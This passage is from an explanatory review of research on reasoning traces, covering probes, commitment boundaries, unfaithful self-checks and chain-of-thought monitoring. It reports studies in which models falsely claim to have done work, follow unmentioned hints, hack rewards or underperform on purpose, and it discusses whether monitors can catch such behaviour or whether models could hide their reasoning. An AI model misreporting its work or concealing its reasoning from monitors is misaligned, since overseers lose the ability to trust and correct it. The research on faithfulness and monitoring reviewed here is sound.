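They calculate the difference at regular points in the trace and average it. As a simplified example, suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 95% over a trace and the monitor's rises steadily from 45% to 95%. The slopes are 0.1 and 0.5 per trace, so the rate is the difference, 0.4. The same calculation works with forced answering in place of the probe.

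| Model | Questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues conclude that reasoning is often performative on easy questions, which mainly require recall, and more genuine on hard ones. The difference is very large for DeepSeek-R1 but smaller for GPT-OSS. A low rate doesn't mean the text contains everything the probe can detect, because the rate is based on how quickly the probe's and monitor's accuracy change, not on how accurate they are. If the probe were always 20 points more accurate than the monitor, the rate would be zero.

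Model size also mattered. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for DeepSeek-R1 was accurate almost immediately. The probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the trace. A large model can therefore recall the answer to a question that a small model has to work through.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces illustrate the difference. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one answer stayed above 90%. On a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in an answer that would be right for Python 2 at first rose to 90%. At step 38, the model considered the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

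### Does backtracking coincide with a change inside the model?

*Reasoning Theater* states in its summary that backtracking and similar passages occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts. Its detailed results support a weaker claim. In DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU-Redux, such passages were still almost half as common in traces where the probe was confident throughout as in the others. If the two kinds of trace were equally long, about a quarter of the passages would be in the confident traces.

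Boppana and colleagues also tested whether such passages occur close to the shifts. They counted a shift when the probability of the probe's leading answer changed by 20% from one step to the next, and looked for passages of reconsideration within ten steps of it. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, these passages were twice as common after a shift as elsewhere, so they may have reflected a change that had already happened. This pattern did not appear on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the passages tended to come before the shifts, so writing them may have helped cause the shifts. The results also changed substantially with the window size and the shift threshold.

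A probe's confidence can still be useful for stopping a trace early. Boppana and colleagues report that this cut tokens by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond with similar accuracy. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence cut tokens by 68% on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. These reductions are much larger than those from Kang and colleagues' text-based method, but the probe only had to choose among four options, often on questions that needed little reasoning.

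### What a probe shows about use

If a probe can predict the final answer from a model's activations, those activations contain information about the answer, but the answer may not be settled yet. On an easy question, the activations might make one option likely without ruling out the others.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) shows that a model can contain information about a calculation before it reliably favours the correct answer. Probes could detect information about carried digits at several stages of an arithmetic task, though less accurately in the middle of the working. The answer the models favoured when asked directly changed substantially during the task and usually became reliably correct only near the end.

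A probe may also detect an answer that the model is about to write but will later reject. In the trace for 17 × 24, for example, a probe just before the first candidate might detect 398 because that is the next number in the text, although the final answer will be 408. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines this problem.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a trace leads to a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, when a wrong trace was paired with a right one, the probe gave the wrong trace a higher error score about 95% of the time. It did better than chance even after the first step. Yet when asked, the model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones.

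Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to correct mistakes. Steering against it raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Choosing among 12 traces by their error scores gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote. Mixing in activations from correct traces damaged the output so badly that accuracy could fall to zero. They conclude that the signal can be used to detect mistakes but not to correct them.

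A simpler explanation is that the probe mostly detects hard problems. That would explain why it could predict failure from the first step but helped little in choosing between attempts at the same problem. Difficulty is probably not the whole explanation for the ordinary models, because Yuan and colleagues found that wrong attempts scored somewhat higher than right attempts at the same problem. They found no such difference for the one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but it had both right and wrong attempts on only 14 problems.

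*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested whether a model uses such information by changing the activations of Gemma 3 27B while it judged its own answers to factual questions. The researchers first disrupted the model's representation of the answer, which left the model unable to detect errors. Restoring the activations at one position brought this ability back, but restoring them at two other positions had no effect, even though probes could decode relevant information at both.

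*COMPASS* (2026) similarly distinguishes the few attention heads that pass a correctness signal on to the output from the many that only contain it. But steering along such directions doesn't always help. In *ChainSearch* (2026), a study of a synthetic search task, steering changed some answers from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, with no consistent improvement.

Adding Ward and colleagues' direction to a model's activations made the model backtrack, but the direction was a poor predictor of when the model would backtrack by itself. It was active in much of the text, and some backtracking occurred without it. A direction can therefore influence a behaviour without being its usual cause.

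### The commitment boundary

Forced answering avoids part of this problem because the model itself produces the answer. Scalena and colleagues used it to find the sentence that raised a model's confidence the most, which they call the *commitment boundary*. After it, the probability of the final answer typically stays nearly constant. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's traces averaged 688 tokens when the model had been confident in another answer before the boundary and 306 when it went directly to the final answer. Separate traces of the same problem also shared most of their abandoned answers, so the model seems prone to particular mistakes.

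Scalena and colleagues found that the boundary's position depended more on the model than on the problem's difficulty, which seems to contradict *Reasoning Theater*. But they excluded every problem that the model could answer correctly without a trace. That probably removed many of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning.

A probe trained on MATH-500 could also detect the boundary in other kinds of problems, but stopping the trace there lowered accuracy. On MATH-500, stopping gpt-oss-20b's trace after five consecutive signals from the probe saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the model's accuracy. Stopping at the first signal saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the accuracy. On a set of logic puzzles, early stopping saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

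Scalena and colleagues also warn against calling the later text useless. It might help the model assess its confidence or prepare for follow-up questions, and forced answering measures neither effect. Forcing an immediate answer can also push a model to commit when it would otherwise have kept deliberating.

### Training a model to stop after committing

Software can cut off the text after the boundary, or training can discourage the model from writing it. Parekh and Goyal (2026) chose training in *Drop the Act*. They used forced answering to find the earliest point in each trace at which the model could give the correct answer, labelled every later step as performative, and trained a probe on these labels. During reinforcement learning, a trace with a high average probe score earned no reward, even if its answer was correct.

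The method should not label corrections as performative, because it starts labeling only when the model first reaches the correct answer. In one grade-school problem, the model first got 1,200, then noticed that it had to subtract a dragon's reach and changed the answer to 200. The method labeled only the restatement after 200 as performative.

The table shows the results for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, both originally trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The performative share is the percentage of traces that the probe flagged, except for tool use, where it is the average percentage of flagged steps.

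| Task | Performative share, ordinary training | With the probe | Accuracy, ordinary training | With the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| Programming | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Parekh and Goyal report reductions of 11 to 100%, but the 100% for grade-school mathematics corresponds to only three traces out of 500. The effect was clearest in programming, where GPT-4.1, which did not see the probe's scores, also judged more traces to be free of such padding (73% compared with 49%). A simple length penalty shortened the traces but raised the performative share to 37.4%.

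The effect on programming accuracy is less clear. In Parekh and Goyal's main comparison, the best accuracy reached during training was 37% with the probe and 30% without it. The accuracy of the finished models, shown in the table, was slightly lower with the probe.

Even if the labels protect corrections, the trained model may make fewer of them. A model can't perfectly distinguish right drafts from wrong ones before checking them, so learning to stop after right drafts may also make it stop more often after wrong ones that a check would have corrected. The dragon problem shows how the labels work, but a better test would compare how often the models correct wrong drafts before and after training.

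### Revision without words

Some models can change their answer before they write anything. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, repeatedly passes its activations through the same four layers before it produces each token. Its training varied the number of passes, so researchers can stop after any pass and see what it would answer.

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, followed Huginn through 30 passes on 260 multiple-choice questions. When asked how starfish are classified, the model first spread its probability over the four options, then favoured "fish", and finally switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm". They counted a switch when one answer led for at least three passes, then another led for at least three and became the final answer.

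The model switched options in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the others. In 72% of the switches, it abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, as with "fish". Cui and Ye interpret this as a quick choice based on superficial similarity, followed by a deeper assessment. The model also took longer to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were unrelated to the question.

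The accuracy comparison does not prove that switching helped, since the model may switch on different kinds of questions from those where it keeps its answer. The abandoned answers are better evidence. All those that Cui and Ye list were wrong, so stopping earlier would not have saved a right answer in those cases. But the model switched to the right answer in only 52% of cases and otherwise replaced one wrong answer with another.

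Patterns that look like a search can have other causes. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) examined two other methods of reasoning in activations, Coconut and CODI, whose models had seemed to explore several paths or store intermediate results. Comparison models without the proposed mechanism showed some of the same patterns. Cui and Ye did not make such a comparison for Huginn. An ordinary model might also favour "fish" in its early layers and "echinoderm" in its later ones, so the switch may not depend on repeated passes through the same layers.

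## What a reader can infer from a stated check

Two checks can read almost alike and have very different effects. Du and colleagues compared such a pair from one geometry solution, and also tested whether the text of a step generally indicates how much the step matters.

They measure importance as *advantage*, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *s* is the question and everything written so far, and *a* is the next step. *V* is the probability that a rollout from *s* reaches a particular target answer, and *Q* is the same probability after the model has written *a*. The geometry check that found a wrong sign has an advantage of 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42, and the other geometry check has an advantage of 0. In most of the study, the target is the answer the model originally gave, right or wrong, so a step that commits the model to a mistake also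 has a positive advantage.

Du and colleagues sampled 50 rollouts at every step of solutions to mathematics problems by small Qwen3 models. Comparing two batches of 50 can reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more, so they pooled rollouts from neighbouring steps and looked for lasting changes. They call a step consequential if it very probably changed the probability by more than 10 points. With thinking mode off, when the model writes a worked solution without a separate trace, only about 1.8% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps were consequential, compared with about 0.5% with thinking mode on.

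A step with no advantage may still be necessary, since every rollout may contain it anyway.

### Judging importance from the text

Du and colleagues gave four Qwen models, with up to 32 billion parameters, the question, the correct answer and the full response, and asked them to estimate the advantage of one step in the response. They also trained versions of the same models, which they call critics, on measurements from other responses.

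The best untrained judge did better than chance, but its score was only a ninth of the highest possible given the noise in the measurements. The critics did much better on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The table shows what percentage of the steps they rated in the top 0.5% for importance were consequential. Picking steps at random would give about 2%.

| Final answer | Critics' top steps that were consequential | Limit set by measurement noise |
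|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | about 61% |
| Right | 8–16% | 72% |

The wrong solutions may have given the critics an easy clue, since the consequential step was often the line stating the final answer. In the correct solutions, the text showed them little about which step had led to success. Larger critics were hardly better than smaller ones, so a more capable reader might not do much better.

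The contrast between right and wrong solutions depends partly on the definition of advantage. Du and colleagues also measured how far each step moved the model towards the correct answer, rather than towards the model's own answer. By this measure, the critics did worse overall, but relative to chance they did at least as well on right solutions as on wrong ones.

The study also found that most rollouts reached the right answer from the first step onwards in 61% of responses with thinking mode on, compared with 24% with it off. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking mode helps mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins", and much less because the model recovers midway.

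The measurements don't quite support that. A rollout from the first step includes everything the model goes on to write, checks and all. A model that made a mistake in every trace and always caught it would therefore have a high chance of success from the first step, even though it needed the check every time. The result shows that success became more predictable from the start, but later checks may still have been useful. The analysis also left out the longest 19% of the thinking traces, where the model may have struggled most.

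### Four claims in "I checked this"

A reader who sees "I checked this" may draw four conclusions, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model wrote a check | The trace, or the record of a search or program run |
| The check was correct | Repeating it, and confirming that it tests the doubtful step |
| The answer depended on it | Rollouts from before and after the check, or an altered result |
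| The answer is right | Outside evidence, or error rates for this model's checks on similar problems |

A stated check can be wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that its lily-pad riddle met the rule against copying existing questions, but the riddle broke that rule. A correct check can have almost no effect on the answer, as when Qwen3.6-35B recalculated the side of an octagon. Even when a correct check does influence the answer, the answer can still be wrong, for example because the check removed only one of two mistakes.

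A passed check is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when wrong drafts rarely pass. If the check repeats the draft's misreading of the question, the words "I checked this" give the reader almost no extra reason to trust the answer.

### Corrections the model doesn't mention

A reader who looks for stated checks in a trace can miss corrections that the text doesn't mention. Faithfulness here means how well the written reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) calls a recovery from an error faithful if the text identifies the error and unfaithful if it doesn't. Most of the recoveries from planted errors in the study were unfaithful in this sense.

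Silent corrections seem to be much rarer when nobody plants an error. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for them in solutions by five models without reasoning training, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another language model searched for steps containing a mistake that later text fixed without comment. It flagged between 0 and 2.1% of the correct answers, depending on the problem set and the model that wrote them.

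In one flagged solution, Bernadette has a 16-minute drive to a film premiere and wants to arrive 5 minutes before Wayne, whose drive takes 4 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that she must leave 9 minutes before Wayne arrives. In the next step it wrote 21 minutes instead, without mentioning the change, and correctly concluded that she must leave 17 minutes before Wayne does.

Arcuschin and colleagues report these cases as a negative result because the models had probably seen many of the questions in training and could recall the answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) nevertheless cites their research for the claim that such errors "appear frequently" in mathematics problems. The low rates don't support that claim.

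Memorisation would still matter to a reader, since an answer recalled from training doesn't come from the written steps. But a hidden calculation isn't needed to explain the premiere example, because the correct working is in the text, which only lacks a note that the model replaced something.

### Influences the model doesn't mention

A model may also base its answer on something that doesn't appear in its trace. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by putting hints in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours one of the answers. According to Du and colleagues, this study and an earlier one found that models frequently follow such hints without mentioning them. The trace may therefore contain a careful review of every option even though the hint decided the answer.

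Even a trace that mentions the hint can be misleading about the rest of the reasoning. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B a set of 100 stories in which most readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, along with a hint that an expert supposedly disagreed. The model judged the narrator not to be in the wrong in 95 cases, compared with 37 without the hint. The share of traces containing at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it.

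In one trace with the hint, the model noted the expert's opinion and wrote that the answer would therefore be B. It added "But I need to make sure", went over the story again and chose B. The usual test would count this trace as faithful because it mentions the expert, but the mention doesn't show whether rereading the story could have changed the answer.

Unfaithful reasoning can also occur without an added hint. Arcuschin and colleagues asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a river is south of a place and whether that place is south of the river. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model tended to give the same answer to both questions and that answer matched a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on similar questions. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget.

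When asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no, citing India's location in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again, arguing that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might find it persuasive. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the contradiction could also arise because the order of the names affects which facts the model recalls.

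These models could perhaps have answered without written reasoning, in which case the text may only have justified an answer they already had. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested whether influences also go unmentioned when the trace is necessary for the answer. They used four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families and counted a trace as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without one.

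In one task, the models diagnosed thyroid disease from a patient's details. To find out how often a detail such as the patient's sex affected the diagnosis, the researchers compared prompts with and without it. If *p*₁ is the share of traces that reach the correct diagnosis with the detail and *p*₀ the share without it, the detail must have influenced at least this fraction of the correct answers:

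*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

If 50% of traces reach the correct diagnosis with the patient's sex in the prompt and 40% without it, *R* is 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%. If the traces were faithful about this influence, at least 20% of the correct responses would mention it.

In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses for which the model needed its trace, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence. Bürger and colleagues point out that a model may need its trace for one part of a task, such as converting laboratory values, and still take another detail into account without writing about it. A reader could therefore see a correct and necessary check of the laboratory values and still not know what else had affected the diagnosis.

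### Summaries and claims in the final answer

Someone who sees only a summary can test even less. The sentence "I verified the result" in a summary is another model's account of what the trace contained. If the summary omits the calculation, the reader can't repeat the check. Without the text of the trace, the reader also can't resume it from the middle. The reader can still test whether the answer is right.

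A model can also claim in its final answer to have done work that it never did. In a post on deception in reasoning models, Halstead and Westover describe asking o3-mini to carry out the algorithm in a piece of code exactly as written and give the result. They report that models sometimes claim to have completed tasks beyond their abilities, and that the reasoning often reveals the deception. OpenAI withholds o3-mini's traces, so the two were presumably reading a summary. A contradiction between the reasoning and the answer is good evidence that the claim is false, but weaker evidence that the model intended to deceive.

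A model can also announce a correction and then fail to make it. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing and behaviour. *Answer Thrashing*, a digest of that part of the card, reports that the model repeatedly wrote "81.0 mW" while trying to give 405 or 810 mW, and complained that it kept writing the wrong number. Such episodes occur in an estimated 0.01% of transcripts, which is too rare to matter much in practice, and the model usually recovers.

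### The case for reading traces

Reading traces is useful for safety research because a model may write down that it intends to do something harmful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argues that automated monitors can detect such statements. A monitor is usually another language model that reads the trace and flags suspicious passages.

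The main argument starts from the limited computation a network can do for each token. A late layer's result can reach the early layers again only through a written token, so a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text at some point. Models also learn to write from human language, so by default people can understand what they write.

This argument applies to self-checks too. If a model can't multiply two large numbers without writing down partial products, a real recalculation has to leave partial products in the trace. If the trace contains only "I checked the multiplication and it is correct", that is weak evidence that the model recalculated. The argument doesn't apply to checks that the model can make in a single step.

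Korbak and colleagues add that models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. Traces have revealed misbehaviour through phrases such as "Let's hack". This habit is less dependable, because training could remove it. A trace that looks harmless is weak evidence of safety if the model could have planned harm without writing about it.

Tests of monitors have had mixed results. Bürger and colleagues cite research in which monitors reliably caught models cheating on programming tasks, and other research in which monitors were less successful at catching models that deliberately underperformed. In earlier experiments, monitors caught nearly everything when the task required the model to reason at length about what the monitor was looking for.

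*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues, defines a model's monitorability by how accurately a monitor can predict some property of its behaviour. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains the score they use:

score = share of true cases detected × share of other cases cleared

A monitor that flags 90% of the cases in which a model used a hint, and correctly leaves 80% of the other cases unflagged, scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores 0 because it leaves none of the other cases unflagged. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies this score to the new model Beam and finds that monitors can reconstruct its steps about as well as those of GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size.

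A monitor's high score does not mean that the trace was useful, because the monitor may do as well with only the model's actions. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) therefore includes the trace's added value as one of its conditions for monitoring. For self-checks, the corresponding test would be whether people who read the trace can predict a wrong answer better than people who see only the question and the answer.

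Models also seem to have limited control over their traces. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models mostly fail to follow instructions about what to write in their traces, although they readily follow such instructions in their final answers. This suggests they would struggle to hide their reasoning on purpose. But *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) warns that instructions to add something to the trace or change its style may be poor tests of whether a model can hide what a monitor needs.

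### Can readers understand what the text does?

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes traces that lack the relevant information from traces that contain it in a form readers can't easily understand. It also notes that a monitor can misjudge a trace that states everything clearly. The thyroid experiment is an example of missing information. Other research examines whether readers understand the information a trace does contain.

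In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue that people shouldn't read a trace as an explanation. They compare the model to someone who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The words on the board have to help that person continue, but they don't have to record every thought, and they could be in a private code. For instance, a program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. Similarly, "I need to reconsider this approach" might be the model's code for something else.

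The whiteboard comparison shows why a trace can leave out so much. The model may also be using words as a private code, though some experiments count against this. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replaced a name in Qwen3-4B's reasoning, the final answer usually changed to match, so the model was evidently using the name in its ordinary sense. Phrases about reconsidering are harder to test this way, because no particular answer follows from them.

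*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tests readers more directly. Its 80 participants read parts of traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on grade-school problems. For each of 50 sentences, they had to choose which of four earlier sentences had influenced it, meaning that the model would write something different without that earlier sentence. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Even where at least half of them agreed, their choice was right only about 40% of the time.

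In one problem, a man runs 60-metre sprints. The sentence to explain was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and one option was an earlier sentence giving that distance. The correct choice was instead "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

This example also shows the limits of the test. The distance was in the question, so deleting one mention of it made no difference, but deleting the "Hmm" sentence changed what the model wrote next. Neither deletion had to affect the final answer, and the models found all these problems easy. Levy and colleagues show that people can't predict the effect of deleting a sentence, but they don't show whether people can recognise a useful check on a hard problem.

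Models that solve more problems don't necessarily write traces that are easier to use. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave two small models the beginnings of correct traces by 12 open-weight reasoning models and measured how often the small models then found the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems itself, but its traces ranked eleventh for usefulness to the small models. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were also among the four most accurate models, and their traces ranked first and third, so the study's summary overstates the result when it says that the highest-performing models rank lowest.

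### How claims of checking affect a judge

Companies increasingly use one language model to review another's work, and the reviewer may see claims that the work has already passed a check. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that such claims made some models more suspicious, though one might expect them to make a reviewer careless.

Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations that had to meet several criteria, such as a low price and good service. Half of the recommendations violated one criterion, and the customer reviews shown to the models always included evidence of the violation. The researchers presented some recommendations with no accompanying account and others with a short or detailed one. The most elaborate version also included a claim that a particular criterion had been re-examined and confirmed, which was false whenever the recommendation violated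 that criterion.

The models rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations whatever the account claimed. But three of them also rejected more of the good ones when the account was elaborate. The table shows how often they rejected good recommendations, with and without a label naming the restaurant on each customer review.

| Model | No account, no labels | Elaborate account, no labels | No account, labels | Elaborate account, labels |
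|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 changed much less. Across all five models without labels, the ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones (d′ in signal detection theory) stayed roughly the same, but the threshold for accepting one (c) rose.

Without labels, wrong rejections most often happened because the model couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. With labels, about half of the wrong rejections happened because no review explicitly confirmed a criterion. Chen and colleagues suggest that a detailed account contains more claims for the reviewer to try to confirm.

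The study used only 19 recommendation tasks, and its accounts came from templates rather than real traces. Reviewers could also always see the evidence against a bad recommendation. A false "I verified this" may well be more persuasive when they can't.

### Reading a short trace

Suppose a user asks: "A shop raises the price of an $80 coat by 25% and later takes 25% off. What does it cost now?" The model writes this invented trace:

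> Up 25% and down 25% cancel out, so $80. Wait, the discount applies to the raised price. 80 × 1.25 = 100, and 100 × 0.75 = 75. Let me double-check: 1.25 × 0.75 = 0.9375, and 0.9375 × 80 = 75. So $75.

The final answer is "$75. I verified this with two independent methods."

The trace contains two checks, and the arithmetic in both is correct. The first led to a revision from $80 to $75, and the second confirmed the new answer. The claim that the methods are independent is doubtful, because both multiply the same numbers and assume that the discount applies to the raised price. If the shop meant 25% of the original price, the coat costs $80, and neither calculation would reveal the mistake. The reader can settle this only by finding out what the shop meant.

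The sentence after "Wait" may not have been needed to correct the answer. To test this, a researcher would sample 100 rollouts from just after "so $80" and another 100 from just after "raised price". If 40 of the first batch and 95 of the second end on $75, the sentence has an advantage of 0.55 and clearly mattered. If 95 end on $75 in both batches, the model would usually have corrected the mistake without that sentence, perhaps in other words.

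The same comparison would probably give the double-check an advantage near zero, because the model had already reached $75. That would not show whether the double-check could have caught a mistake. To test this, the researcher could change the first result from 75 to 70, cut the trace after "Let me double-check:" and let the model continue. The share of rollouts that return to $75 estimates how often the model catches this kind of error. Rollouts from the same point with the correct 75 would show how often the check changes a right answer to a wrong one.

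The answer may also depend on something other than the calculations in the trace. Suppose the user had added "I think it's $75" to the question. The model may have followed this remark even if the trace doesn't mention it. The researcher can test this by asking the question many times with and without the remark. If the model answers $75 in 96% of cases with it and 72% without it, the remark influenced at least a quarter of the $75 answers given with it, since (96 − 72) / 96 = 0.25. The comparison can't show whether the remark influenced the answer in this particular trace.
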